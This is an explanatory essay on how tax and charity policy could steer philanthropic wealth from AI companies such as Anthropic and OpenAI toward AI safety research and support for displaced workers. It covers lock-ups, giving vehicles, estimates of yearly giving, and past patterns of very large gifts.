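# Steering AI Fortunes Toward Safety Research and Public Needs: What Tax and Charity Policy Can Do

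## How AI shares become charitable gifts

Shareholders in artificial intelligence companies have promised large parts of their holdings to charity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put 5% of its stock into a fund for public benefit, and its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. A nonprofit foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Almost all of this wealth is stock, and little of it has yet reached charities that run shelters or pay researchers.

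US tax law rewards donors for giving, and state attorneys general supervise money that belongs to charities. Legislators and officials could therefore steer this money at several points toward needs that donors and markets neglect. Two candidates are AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems under control and prevent severe harm from them, and support for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Whether a rule works depends a good deal on who holds the shares when it takes effect, so this section follows some of them from start to finish.

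### From private stock to a grant

Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, put the seven founders' combined holding at roughly 1.69 billion shares, an average of about 240 million each. In October 2026, a few weeks before the company first sold stock to the public, one million of a co-founder's shares were worth about $59 million on paper, based on the price of about $59 a share that investors paid in the last private funding round.

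No public market for the stock existed at that point, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document that a US company files before it offers shares to the public. A charity that received such shares could seldom sell them quickly, and it could not pay nurses or researchers with them. Some owners still give at this stage. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early Anthropic investor, and his wife Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025, according to Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

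Our founder has so far made only a revocable pledge, a public promise to give that the donor may lawfully withdraw. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Courts sometimes enforce a signed pledge to a named charity, but if the donor has named no recipient, no charity can sue to enforce the pledge.

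On November 18, 2026, Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, followed the price over the next three trading sessions. The founder's million shares were worth $83 million at the offering price, $111.5 million at the first trade the next morning and $87.6 million at the close on the following Monday, but the founder could not sell them at any of these prices.

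The obstacle was the lock-up, the period after an offering in which existing holders may not sell. Holders agree to it by contract, usually with the banks that run the offering, because a rush of insiders' shares onto the market would push the price down. The customary length is 180 days, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Most Anthropic holders face a lock-up of up to 180 days, which runs to mid-May 2027, while the founders face up to 365 days. Some of the founders' shares can be released around the 180-day mark, and the rest could be released early once the company has reported its results for the third quarter of 2027. Companies usually report that quarter in late October or November, so the early release would probably come only a few weeks before the full lock-up ends.

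A lock-up can stop gifts as well as sales. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The restriction does not apply to a founder's other money. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that at least one co-founder would donate within weeks to Trump Accounts, a federal savings program for children.

Suppose that in November 2027 the founder gives the million shares to a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which the donor later recommends grants. This charity, called the sponsor, takes legal ownership of the shares, normally sells them soon afterwards and credits the cash to the account. The gift is now legally complete, although no working charity has received anything. A working charity receives money when the founder recommends a grant and the sponsor, after checking that the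 recipient qualifies, sends the money.

This last step can be quick when the donor wants it to be. In November 2026 Anthropic promised $50 million to an account of this kind, run by the San Francisco Foundation, to support Bay Area nonprofits until the end of 2027. According to Canelakes, the first $500,000, or 1% of the pledge, went out within weeks to a food bank, a winter shelter, the charity GLIDE and a firefighters' toy program. The company chose the 2027 end date itself, and no federal rule sets a deadline for paying out the rest.

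### Five routes for the money

The founder had choices besides a donor-advised fund. Sataua notes that the co-founders could meet their pledges through charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles. Five routes matter for AI wealth.

The simplest way to donate shares is to give them directly to a public charity. Public charities, such as universities, hospitals and food banks, qualify through broad public support or the type of work they do. The charity's board decides how to spend the money. The donor may attach a written restriction ("for AI safety research only"), which a state attorney general can generally enforce, but cannot reclaim the money just because priorities have changed.

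A donor to a donor-advised fund gives up legal ownership of the gift but keeps much practical influence over it, because the fund's sponsor seldom refuses a recommendation. Anthropic works with providers of these funds, including Daffy, and about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation program. Anthropic matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones, so a longer-serving employee who gives 1,000 shares brings 4,000 to charity. The matching shares are non-voting but generally convert to ordinary voting stock when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so the sponsor can sell them much like any other shares once the lock-up ends.

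Donors who want formal control tend to set up a private foundation, a charity usually funded by one person, family or company. The founder and relatives can sit on the board, hire the staff and choose every grant. Private foundations face more rules than the other charitable routes. Among other requirements, they must pay out roughly 5% of their investment assets each year and file an annual public return that lists grants and large contributors.

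A giving company is an ordinary limited liability company (LLC) that its owner uses for giving. It has no tax exemption and may also invest in businesses or pay for political work. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose a wholly owned LLC over a tax-exempt charity for its Public Benefit Fund so it could move between forms of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving, a limit the LLC form does not impose. It has announced no timetable for distributions.

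In the fifth route, a charity owns part of the AI company. The main case is the OpenAI foundation, which holds 26% of OpenAI and can appoint the company's board (Olson 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). Anthropic's fund, by contrast, belongs to the company whose shares it holds. The OpenAI stake is already charitable property, so it doesn't depend on a founder keeping a promise to give. To fund grants from the stake, however, the foundation must first sell shares, borrow against them or receive dividends.

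| Route | Who controls the money | Can the donor take it back? | Deadline for spending | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gift to a public charity | The charity's board, within any written restriction | No | None in general law | The charity's annual return, usually without donors' names |
| Donor-advised fund | The sponsor in law; the donor in practice | No | None for the account | The sponsor's totals and grants, but not which account paid for which grant |
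| Private foundation | A board that the donor may lead | No | Roughly 5% of investment assets a year | An annual return with assets, grants and large contributors |
| Giving company (LLC) | Its owner | Yes, until it pays the money out | None | Very little beyond what the owner publishes |
| Charity that owns part of the AI company | The charity's board | No | None for a public charity; the 5% rule for a private foundation | The charity's annual return, and the company's own disclosures |

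Donors can also combine these routes. A founder can fund a private foundation, which can grant money to a donor-advised fund, which can later grant it to a university. Adding up the "charitable gifts" at each step would count the same dollar three times.

Control of the money is also separate from control of the company. Anthropic's filing describes a special share, held by an LLC of the co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. A separate trust elects most of the board. Co-founders remain members of the LLC as long as they keep 2% of the Class A shares they held at the offering, so, as Sataua points out, a founder could give away 98% and still help decide how the special share votes. Under two irrevocable proxies attached to the filing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, votes the shares of two charitable stockholders, according to Rijo (2026),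 *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. People other than Amodei gave those shares, according to Dina (2026), *Dario Amodei's 80% pledge is 'voluntary, revocable', Anthropic says*. A legislator who hopes that charitable shareholders will act as a check on an AI company therefore needs to ask who votes the stock as well as who owns it.

### Why some causes go short

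Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep people who did not pay from benefiting. Street lighting is a standard example. A published safety technique is another, because any company can use it without leaving less for others, and it makes even people who have never heard of it safer.

In a hypothetical case, a research team could spend $10 million to develop a test that catches AI systems concealing their mistakes, and would publish it. Twenty AI companies would each gain $1 million from the test, and 100 million members of the public would each gain safety worth $1. The total benefit would be $120 million, twelve times the cost. Yet no single company would spend $10 million to gain $1 million, and nobody could collect a dollar each from 100 million people who would get the benefit anyway. A public good is worth paying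 for when its total benefit to everyone exceeds its cost, but each buyer in a market compares the cost with only their own benefit, so markets supply too little of it.

Donors fill part of this gap because they care about benefits to other people, but they have reasons to hold back. Even if two donors would each pay the full $10 million rather than let the project fail, each would prefer that the other paid, so both may wait. Donors also give partly for private returns such as recognition, which may draw them to a hospital wing that can bear their name over a technique in general use. And they choose causes according to their own sympathies, which may leave out people abroad or not yet born.

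The waiting game is a weaker explanation when one donor is rich enough to pay for a whole field. An average Anthropic founder's pledge came to about $16 billion at the offering price, and someone with that much does not need partners for a $10 million project. Funding then depends on whether the donor wants the project and can judge it well. A founder who keeps some stock or a vote may also have a conflict of interest, with something to lose from research that finds faults in the company's products.

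Support for displaced workers fits the definition less neatly. Cash that pays one family's rent cannot pay another's, so the payment is a private good. But many people besides the recipient want the hardship relieved. They get what they want even when somebody else pays, so each has a reason to leave the giving to others.

### What a policy can change

A government that wants these fortunes to do more public good can try to change how much owners give, when charities receive the gifts, what route the gifts take and which causes they support. Most policy tools mainly affect one or two of these, and a tool that succeeds on one may do nothing for the others.

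The founder with the million shares has already promised to give them, so a tax break that rewards the gift may cost the Treasury money without increasing the amount given. The useful measure is additionality, the part of a gift that the donor would not have made without the policy. If the pledge is revocable, a policy might add money by making the donor less likely to withdraw it, but that effect is hard to observe.

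A lock-up delays the gift, and after that a donor-advised fund can legally hold the proceeds indefinitely. Charities also need time to prepare for the money. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has spent part of 2026 securing investment for a supply chain that can deliver many more phones. A rule that forced money out faster than charities could use it would not get help to people any sooner.

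The route matters to a government mostly because it determines which other legal controls apply. An attorney general has far more authority over a charity's shares than over an owner's LLC, and a reporter can read a private foundation's grant list but usually cannot trace a grant to an account in a donor-advised fund. A credit for AI safety research could bring in new money, or it could draw the founder's million shares away from a global health charity that would otherwise have received them. Economists would call the second result displacement, since total giving would not rise. Displacement may still be worthwhile if safety research needs the money more, but the case for the credit then has to rest on that comparison.

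Changes in one of the four can undo gains in another. If Congress only set a spending deadline for donor-advised funds, existing accounts would pay out sooner. But a founder who had not yet given could put the shares into a giving company instead, which has no deadline and allows the owner to take them back.

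## Estimating how much will be given, and when

Journalists usually value a pledge of shares by multiplying the number of shares by the latest price. That gives a single total, but charities planning their hiring and legislators planning programs need to know how much money will arrive each year. Estimating that also requires the price at which the shares eventually sell, the fraction of the pledge that donors fulfill, and the number of years over which they spend the money.

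yearly giving = (shares promised × sale price × fraction kept) ÷ years of spending

Nobody knows any of the three for the AI fortunes, but there is some evidence on each, and it narrows the range more than the headlines suggest.

### The founders' shares

Dario Amodei set out the Anthropic founders' pledge in a January 2026 essay, arguing that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences. The promised 80% comes to about 1.35 billion shares. Sataua valued them at about $79 billion in October, using the last private price. Less than a month later, Pollard valued them at $112 billion using the offering price, although the pledge had not grown. Each $10 change in the share price changes the pledge's value by about $13.5 billion, more than the roughly $8 billion that Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker Moskovitz and Tuna formed, has directed to charity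 since 2014.

These values also assume that buyers would pay the quoted price for all the shares. Anthropic's whole offering was 1.127 billion shares, including the extra shares the banks chose to buy, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The founders have pledged more shares than that. Since charities normally sell donated stock soon after receiving it, a founder who gave everything in one month would probably raise less per share for charity than one who spread the gifts over several years.

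### The employees' shares and the match

Anthropic's staff have promised less than the founders, but their money is closer to being donated. The company's early job advertisements offered to match donated shares three to one, on up to half of an employee's equity grant. Later advertisements offered one to one, on up to a quarter. For a grant of 1,000 shares, the largest matched donation would therefore give charity 2,000 shares under the early terms (500 from the employee and 1,500 from the company), but only 500 under the later terms (250 from each).

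About half of the company's roughly 5,300 employees take part. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that, at $95 a share, the staff's pledged stock is worth about $23 billion and the company's match roughly $53 billion. The company would therefore add about 2.3 shares for each employee share, which implies that nearly two thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the three-to-one terms. So most of this money depends on the choices of people who joined early. Split evenly among participants, the $23 billion would be nearly $9 million each, though some of the stock may belong to people who have since left.

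At the offering price, the staff's shares and the match together would be worth about $66 billion. The match makes the staff's promise somewhat firmer than the founders', because an employee who backs out keeps the shares but loses the match of up to three shares for charity on each one. Anthropic has also begun to account for the cost of its giving. According to The Information's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, the financial figures it gave prospective investors included a large non-cash expense for that giving.

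The timing depends on the lock-up, which lifts in stages. On the first trading day, current and former staff, along with directors and officers who are not founders, could sell up to 10% of their locked-up securities, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Later stages release other locked shares, including those of outside investors.

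| Earliest date | Shares that holders may start to sell |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | Up to 315 million (staff, and non-founder directors and officers) |
| December 15, 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | Up to 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | About 1.7 billion |
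| Around mid-May 2027 | The remaining staff shares, and a portion of the founders' |
| By mid-November 2027 | The rest of the founders' shares |

The first large transfers into donor-advised funds will probably come in the spring of 2027, when most of the employees' shares become free. Grants to working charities will follow at whatever pace the employees choose.

### The $37 billion estimate

Many discussions of AI philanthropy start from Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. Ransohoff, who heads public goods at the payments company Stripe, published the estimate in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026). She started from the OpenAI foundation's stake, then worth about $220 billion, and added the Anthropic founders' pledge and the employee match.

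Americans gave $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, 5.7% more than the year before, according to the standard annual survey of US giving, as reported in The NonProfit Times' *Giving USA* (2026). Another $37 billion would raise that total by 6%, more than a typical year's growth, and the money would come from a few thousand people and one foundation.

The estimate counts what donors intend to give, so it would be too high if a founder gave 30% instead of 80%, even if share prices didn't change. It also uses market values from May 2026, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sold stock to the public. Anthropic's founders have since gained on paper, and the company has created its Public Benefit Fund. An update might well be higher, although a valuation that can rise by half in a few months could also fall sharply.

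The speed of spending is harder to defend. At May's value for the OpenAI stake and the offering price for Anthropic's shares, the foundation, the founders and the employees with their match have about $400 billion together. To give $37 billion a year, they would have to spend more than 9% of it annually. Private foundations must pay out roughly 5%, which would come to about $20 billion. The OpenAI stake makes up more than half of the total, and the foundation has to turn it into cash before spending it.

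Some of the $37 billion would also not be new giving, because some of these donors gave before they were rich, and some would have given to charity regardless of what they had invested in. Ransohoff's figure is a fair estimate of what the donors could give if they moved quickly, but it is probably too high as a forecast of what charities will receive in 2028.

### How often the rich have kept such promises

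The nearest precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Signers promise publicly to give away more than half of their wealth, during their lives or in their wills. Like the Anthropic founders' promise, it has no legal force.

In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning research group in Washington, reviewed signers' giving in *The Giving Pledge at 15*. It judged that eight of the 22 US signers who had died had given away at least half of their wealth, either before death or through their estates. Among the original US signers still alive, it found that only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, had done so. The 32 original signers who were still billionaires had become 283% richer since 2010, or about 9% a year after their gifts, so their wealth grew faster than they gave it away. About 80% of the roughly $206 billion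 that the 2010 signers had given went to private foundations, many of which still held much of it.

The Giving Pledge organization objected that the review used incomplete data and left out some kinds of giving. The objection has some force, because outsiders estimate billionaires' wealth from public sources and can miss gifts made anonymously or through a giving company. The institute also campaigns for stricter rules on foundations, so it has an interest in a poor result, just as the organization has an interest in a good one. Living signers haven't broken the pledge either, since it allows them to wait until they die.

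The 22 deaths are therefore the cleaner test, but estates can take years to pay out. Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder, signed the pledge in 2010 and died in 2018, but his estate's $3.1 billion bequest reached charity only in 2025, according to Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026). A count made soon after a death can miss such a gift. Eight out of 22 is also a count of people, not dollars, so a signer who gave away 40% of a fortune counts as failing despite giving most of the promised money. A planner could reasonably assume that more than a third of the promised dollars will arrive, but this record offers little support for assuming that all of them will.

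The Anthropic founders may do better. They have promised 80% of their wealth, while the Giving Pledge asks for half, and the company has repeated the promise in a document that investors rely on. But the promise has no deadline and most of the founders are in their thirties and forties, so it could lawfully go unfulfilled for half a century.

A promise can also fail when the donor still means to keep it. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and several colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to spend at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion, on projects to protect humanity's long-term future, including AI safety. By the summer it had committed more than $130 million. Bankman-Fried's fortune was mainly his stakes in FTX and in his trading firm, Alameda Research. In November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits,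 FTX could not repay them, and his fortune of about $16 billion disappeared within days. The fund's staff resigned on November 10, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund probably could not honor many of its grants.

Some charities lost money they had already received. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, agreed to return about $27 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

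Anthropic is a listed company with audited accounts, and charities would not have to return past gifts if its share price fell. The cases are similar in a narrower way, because both promises rested on the value of one young company, and grantees had no claim on the donors' other assets. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, told Pollard that charities close to effective altruism, the movement Bankman-Fried supported, have learned not to rely too heavily on a single funder.

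### What brings giving forward or holds it back

A high share price helps giving, and not only because each donated share is worth more. Jon Bergdoll, of the Indiana University school that conducts the Giving USA research, says in *Donors gave U.S. charities $617 billion in 2025* (Childress, 2026) that the stock market has become an increasingly strong predictor of giving, and he expects charities' income to become less predictable as a result. The link is even tighter for AI wealth because the donors hold so much of their money in the company that made them rich.

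A lock-up makes this worse by forcing donors to wait while the price moves. Anthropic's stock fell 21% from its first trade to its close two trading days later, and the founders could not sell. The Information's *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that shares in Cerebras, which makes AI chips, dropped sharply in the six months after its offering, and employees who had held on to their stock lost out. The releases themselves may also push Anthropic's price down, because buyers know that the owners can then sell, even though many will not. MarketWatch counted about 15.5 billion shares under lock-up and similar agreements, including shares that staff and lenders can still acquire, compared with the 1.127 billion sold in the offering.

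Founders are also often reluctant to give shares away because they want to keep control. When their votes come with their own shares, giving the shares away usually means giving up votes. Anthropic's share structure mostly removes this obstacle. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the company has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public. The founders' joint LLC holds a special share of another class that carries 50.1% of the votes, even when the founders give away ordinary shares.

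A founder must keep 2% of their holding to stay in the LLC. For a founder with the average holding, all in Class A stock, that is about 4.8 million shares, worth roughly $400 million at the offering price. Giving away the pledged 80% would leave that founder with 48 million shares, ten times the minimum. The special vote ends only if the LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely.

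This removes a common excuse for delay, so a policy adviser should not expect the founders to hold back shares to keep their votes. A rule that protected founders' votes when they gave shares away would add little in Anthropic's case, though it may matter more at other AI companies.

Donors also differ in how urgent they think the need is. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives have given away their fortunes, but that the perceived dangers and promise of AI should push this group to act faster. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund provider Daffy, expects the same of younger donors, although his company makes money from their accounts. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which directs money to global health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expects considerably more funding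 for such work in future. Expected gifts from some donors can therefore lead others to commit more money before any lock-up ends.

Someone still has to find and check projects. "Deploying philanthropic capital is hard," Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard. Coefficient Giving has given $8 billion since 2014, or roughly $700 million a year, and that took a professional staff and a decade of practice.

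### A range from the founders' pledge

Applying the formula to the evidence gives a wide range of estimates. Every case starts from $112 billion, the value of the founders' pledge at the offering price.

| Case | Share price | Fraction kept | Years of spending | Giving per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and complete | Offering price | All | 5 | $22.4 billion |
| Fast, after a fall in the stock | Half | All | 5 | $11.2 billion |
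| Middling | Offering price | Three quarters | 10 | $8.4 billion |
| Slow, after a fall in the stock | Half | Three quarters | 20 | $2.1 billion |

The top case is almost eleven times the bottom one. Halving the price accounts for a factor of two, broken promises for a factor of one and a third, and spending over 20 years instead of five for the remaining factor of four. Spending over 20 years means spending 5% of the original sum each year, the same rate that the law requires of private foundations. A founder who put the money into an ordinary foundation and paid out only the legal minimum would be close to that pace, and might never spend it all.

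Giving could fall below the bottom case. If the founders gave eight of every 22 dollars they pledged, matching the Giving Pledge's rate of eight out of 22, and the share price halved and the money were spent over 20 years, the yearly sum would be about $1 billion. If the stock became worthless, as FTX's did, the sum would be zero.

Simple division also leaves out investment growth, which adds more when donors give slowly. If the unspent money earned 5% a year, level payments over 20 years in the bottom case would come to about $3.4 billion a year, for a total of $67 billion instead of $42 billion. The fast case would gain much less, rising to about $26 billion a year. Whether the extra money justifies the delay depends on the cause. Later money would not help with a safety problem that researchers must solve before the next generation of AI systems arrives.

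In all of these cases, little will be given in the first year. The founders cannot give most of their shares before late 2027 unless Anthropic releases them early, so a charity that budgets for a steady $22.4 billion a year from January 2027 would expect money too early, even if the founders kept every promise.

National statistics are too imprecise to show which case is coming true. Giving USA first estimated total US giving for 2024 at $592.5 billion, but the 5.7% rise it now reports for 2025 implies a 2024 total of about $584 billion. That revision is four times the yearly sum in the bottom case. The founders' filings will be more useful, because federal securities rules require a listed company's directors and senior officers to report gifts of its stock within two business days. Outsiders will be able to see when founders in those posts give shares away, but not when a working charity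 receives the money.

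## Where very large gifts go, and whether advice changes that

Without policy changes, the best guide to where AI fortunes would go is where other very large gifts have gone. Most of that money goes to foundations and universities, and little goes directly to people in need. Some advisers try to change donors' choices with evidence about which charities do the most good, and a few of the largest AI donors have worked with them for years.

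### What the largest donors fund

Americans as a whole give slightly more to human services, such as food banks, shelters and job training, than to education. Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) put human services at $99.5 billion and education at $92 billion. Religion received the most, at $151.6 billion.

People who give millions at a time choose differently. Researchers at Indiana University added up publicly announced US gifts of $1 million or more from 2000 to 2011. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that higher education received $86 billion and human services only $9 billion, nearly a fifth of which came from a single $1.7 billion gift. Individuals gave 8% of the human services money, and most of the large gifts to these charities came from foundations and companies.

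The pattern was similar in 2025. The fundraising consultancy Marts&Lundy counted 355 gifts of $10 million or more that year. Excluding gifts to private foundations, higher education received 71% of the money, health 12% and the arts 5%, according to The NonProfit Times' *Higher Ed Rules, Healthcare Sags When It Comes To Major Gifts*. Independent schools received $201 million, or about 1%, according to Marts&Lundy's *What 2025's Largest Gifts Reveal About Donor Priorities*. All other causes, including social services and environmental groups, received the remaining 11% or so.

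The largest donors give mainly to foundations, often their own. *Philanthropy 50* (Di Mento, 2026) ranks the 50 biggest US donors of 2025 for the Chronicle of Philanthropy, a trade newspaper. They gave or pledged $22.4 billion, with a median of $105 million per donor. Of the total, $12 billion went to foundations, $2.5 billion to colleges and $1.2 billion to hospitals and medical centers, according to eJewishPhilanthropy's *Bloomberg again named top philanthropist, despite being outspent by Dells and Scott*.

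The table puts the four counts side by side. A dash marks a figure that the published summaries leave out.

| Recipient | All US giving, 2025 | Announced gifts of $1 million or more, 2000–2011 | Gifts of $10 million or more, 2025 | 50 largest donors, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | $79.1 billion | $97 billion | Not counted | $12 billion |
| Education (colleges only in the last three columns) | $92.0 billion | $86 billion | About $10 billion | $2.5 billion |
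| Health | $61.4 billion | – | $1.7 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Arts | $27.3 billion | $15 billion | $0.6 billion | – |
| Human services | $99.5 billion | $9 billion | At most about $1.5 billion | – |

Di Mento also gives each donor's top cause. The list has 51 entries because of ties, and 15 entries are marked "various." Of the other 36, ten gave mainly to health care or medical research, seven to higher education, four to athletics and four to building projects. None of the entries lists AI safety as the top cause, and only one lists relief of poverty or hunger. That entry is for Jacklyn and Miguel Bezos, the parents of Amazon's founder, who pledged up to $500 million to UNICEF to fight malnutrition. Athletics drew $871 million, most of it for university sports, according to the Butler Eagle's *Michael Bloomberg, biggest donor of 2025, tops Philanthropy 50 list* (2026).

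These preferences go back at least two decades. Colleges, health organizations and the arts received nearly 80% of the money in gifts of $10 million or more from 2001 to 2003, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Growing Share of 'Megagifts' Goes to Colleges, Hospitals, and Museums, Study Finds* (2007). Their share in Marts&Lundy's 2025 count was 88%, although the two studies used different rules. The pattern will probably continue unless AI donors differ from earlier ones.

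### What the figures leave out

Donors set aside the $12 billion for foundations in 2025, and much of it will reach working charities years later. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How the Chronicle Compiled Its List of the Top 50 Donors* (2025) explains that the ranking counts gifts into a donor's own foundation or donor-advised fund but, to avoid double counting, excludes the grants that come out. Bill Gates's $3.7 billion went to the Gates Foundation, which spends heavily on health in poor countries. The list therefore understates how much the largest donors do for people in need, by an amount that can't be calculated from the list.

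The ranking also misses two of the year's largest commitments. MacKenzie Scott, the former wife of Jeff Bezos, gave about $7 billion in 2025, but she doesn't tell the newspaper how much she puts into her donor-advised funds. Michael and Susan Dell pledged $6.25 billion for the investment accounts of 25 million children. The newspaper counts only gifts to organizations with charity or foundation status (ThinkAdvisor 2026), and it was unclear whether the Dells' money would go through one. Together the two commitments equal about 60% of the list's total. Scott has written that about 75% of her fund's 2024 grants went to groups working on economic security and opportunity, but she too gave heavily to colleges in 2025, making 32 gifts worth $1.1 billion.

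Many big gifts never become public. *Million Dollar and Up Donors/Investors* (Center on Philanthropy at Indiana University, 2010) cites an estimate that lists of public gifts include a quarter to a half of all gifts of that size, partly because social service agencies, hospitals and religious groups do not report them systematically. The missing gifts are too few to explain the result. Even if the researchers had counted every gift to a university but only a quarter of the gifts to human services, the true human services total would be $36 billion, still well under half of the $86 billion.

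The way one gift is counted can also change the results. Phil Knight, who co-founded Nike, and his wife Penny pledged $2 billion to a cancer institute at Oregon Health & Science University. Marts&Lundy treated it as a gift to higher education. Counting it as a health gift instead would cut higher education's share from 71% to about 57% and more than double health's, to about 26%. The Chronicle's list credits the Knights with only $866 million for the year, so it cannot have counted the full pledge.

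None of these counts has a category for AI safety research. A grant to a university laboratory would normally appear under education, and one to an independent institute would fall under "public-society benefit," which Fortune describes as including advocacy groups, independent research institutions and donor-advised funds. Officials therefore could not tell from the national statistics whether a tax credit had raised giving to safety research.

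### Why universities and hospitals attract large gifts

Donors tend to give to institutions they know, and many give close to home. Butler Eagle reported that more than 35 of the 51 donors on the Chronicle's list had long relationships, often of five to ten years or more, with the charity that received most of their money in 2025. Jon Gray, an executive at the investment firm Blackstone, and his wife Mindy fund research on BRCA mutations, which can cause inherited cancers, because Mindy's sister died of such a cancer at 44. James Anderson, an automotive consultant, and his wife gave $50 million to Wayne State University, where he had studied. In the Indiana study, about half of the million-dollar donors lived in the same state as the recipient.

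Surveys of less wealthy donors show a similar pattern. Bank of America's *Navigating change with purpose* (2025) covered 1,514 households with more than $1 million in assets besides their home, or an income of at least $200,000. Personal values guided 68% of donors in their choice of cause. Bailey's *How Affluent Americans Give* reports that first-hand experience influenced 50%. Only 20% tracked whether their giving worked. The median household was worth $2 million, so the survey provides little evidence about billionaires. These households also gave 16% of their money to basic needs and 14% to higher education, much closer to the national pattern than to the largest donors' giving.

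Public recognition increases giving, at least for small gifts. In an experiment described in Dean Karlan and Margaret McConnell's *Hey Look at Me* (2014), callers promised some donors to a Yale University service club public recognition for a gift, and the promise increased giving. A follow-up laboratory experiment suggested that people wanted to improve their image rather than inspire others to give. Billionaires already have plenty of publicity, so recognition may affect them less, or it may have to be something larger, such as a building named after them.

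A wealthy donor also needs a recipient that can handle the money. Gary Tobin, who studied large gifts in the late 1990s, suggested in The Chronicle of Philanthropy that donors trust large, prestigious organizations to use money as intended. Ann Kaplan, who ran the main annual survey of college giving, told the Chronicle that big universities have bigger needs and "bigger cases for support." Twenty institutions collected 27% of the money given in 2016 to the more than 800 colleges in the survey. A $100 million gift can endow a research center at one of them, but a typical shelter would have no way to spend it.

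Universities and hospitals also work hard for these gifts. Medical schools and teaching hospitals spent an average of $12.5 million each on fundraising in 2024–2025, at a median cost of 12 cents per dollar raised, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges. Bruce Flessner, a fundraising consultant, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the great universities "chased extraordinarily wealthy people" and that most other charities aren't set up to do so. The effort goes mainly to a few people, since 2% of donors gave 89% of the money donated to colleges in fiscal 2025, The EDU Ledger reported. Fundraising may not cause all of the giving, because a hospital with rich patients has more reason to hire fundraisers.

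AI safety groups and charities for displaced workers lack most of these advantages. They have no alumni and few former patients, and many are too young or small to absorb a nine-figure gift. An AI founder who waits to be asked will mostly hear from universities and hospitals.

### Advisers who compare causes

Several nonprofits offer donors another starting point. GiveWell, which two former hedge fund analysts founded in 2007, searches for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. Its staff read the trials of a program, such as handing out bed nets against malaria, estimate what it costs and achieves, compare the result with giving poor families cash, and publish the calculations. GiveWell directs several hundred million dollars a year, mostly to health programs in Africa and South Asia.

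Founders Pledge works with entrepreneurs before they become rich. Its members promise to give away part of what they receive when they sell their company, and the promise is legally binding, unlike the Anthropic founders' pledge. Its staff research charities and advise members on grants. Longview Philanthropy advises large donors on catastrophic risks, including those from AI.

Allardice and Goldberg (2026) write in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* that, without such help, some newly rich people retreat into their work, while others give to the first credible organization with a compelling pitch. Nick Allardice runs GiveDirectly and David Goldberg founded Founders Pledge, so both gain if donors seek advice. But Bailey reports that 37% of donors in the Bank of America survey also named identifying what they care about as a challenge.

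Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are the clearest case of advice shaping the use of a very large fortune. They began working with GiveWell in the early 2010s, and that work grew into Coefficient Giving, which funds global health, farm animal welfare and AI safety. Few fortunes of that size have gone to such causes, but the couple sought advice, so their case tells us little about how advice would affect donors who are less open to it. There seems to be no public total for what AI employees have committed through advisers like these.

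### Experiments on informing donors

Most people have little idea how much charities differ in the good they do per dollar. In *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness* (2020), the psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked members of the public to compare charities that help the world's poor. Respondents guessed that the best charities did about 1.5 times as much good per dollar as the average one, while experts estimated about 100 times. Participants who learned of the large difference then gave more to the most effective charity and less to an average one.

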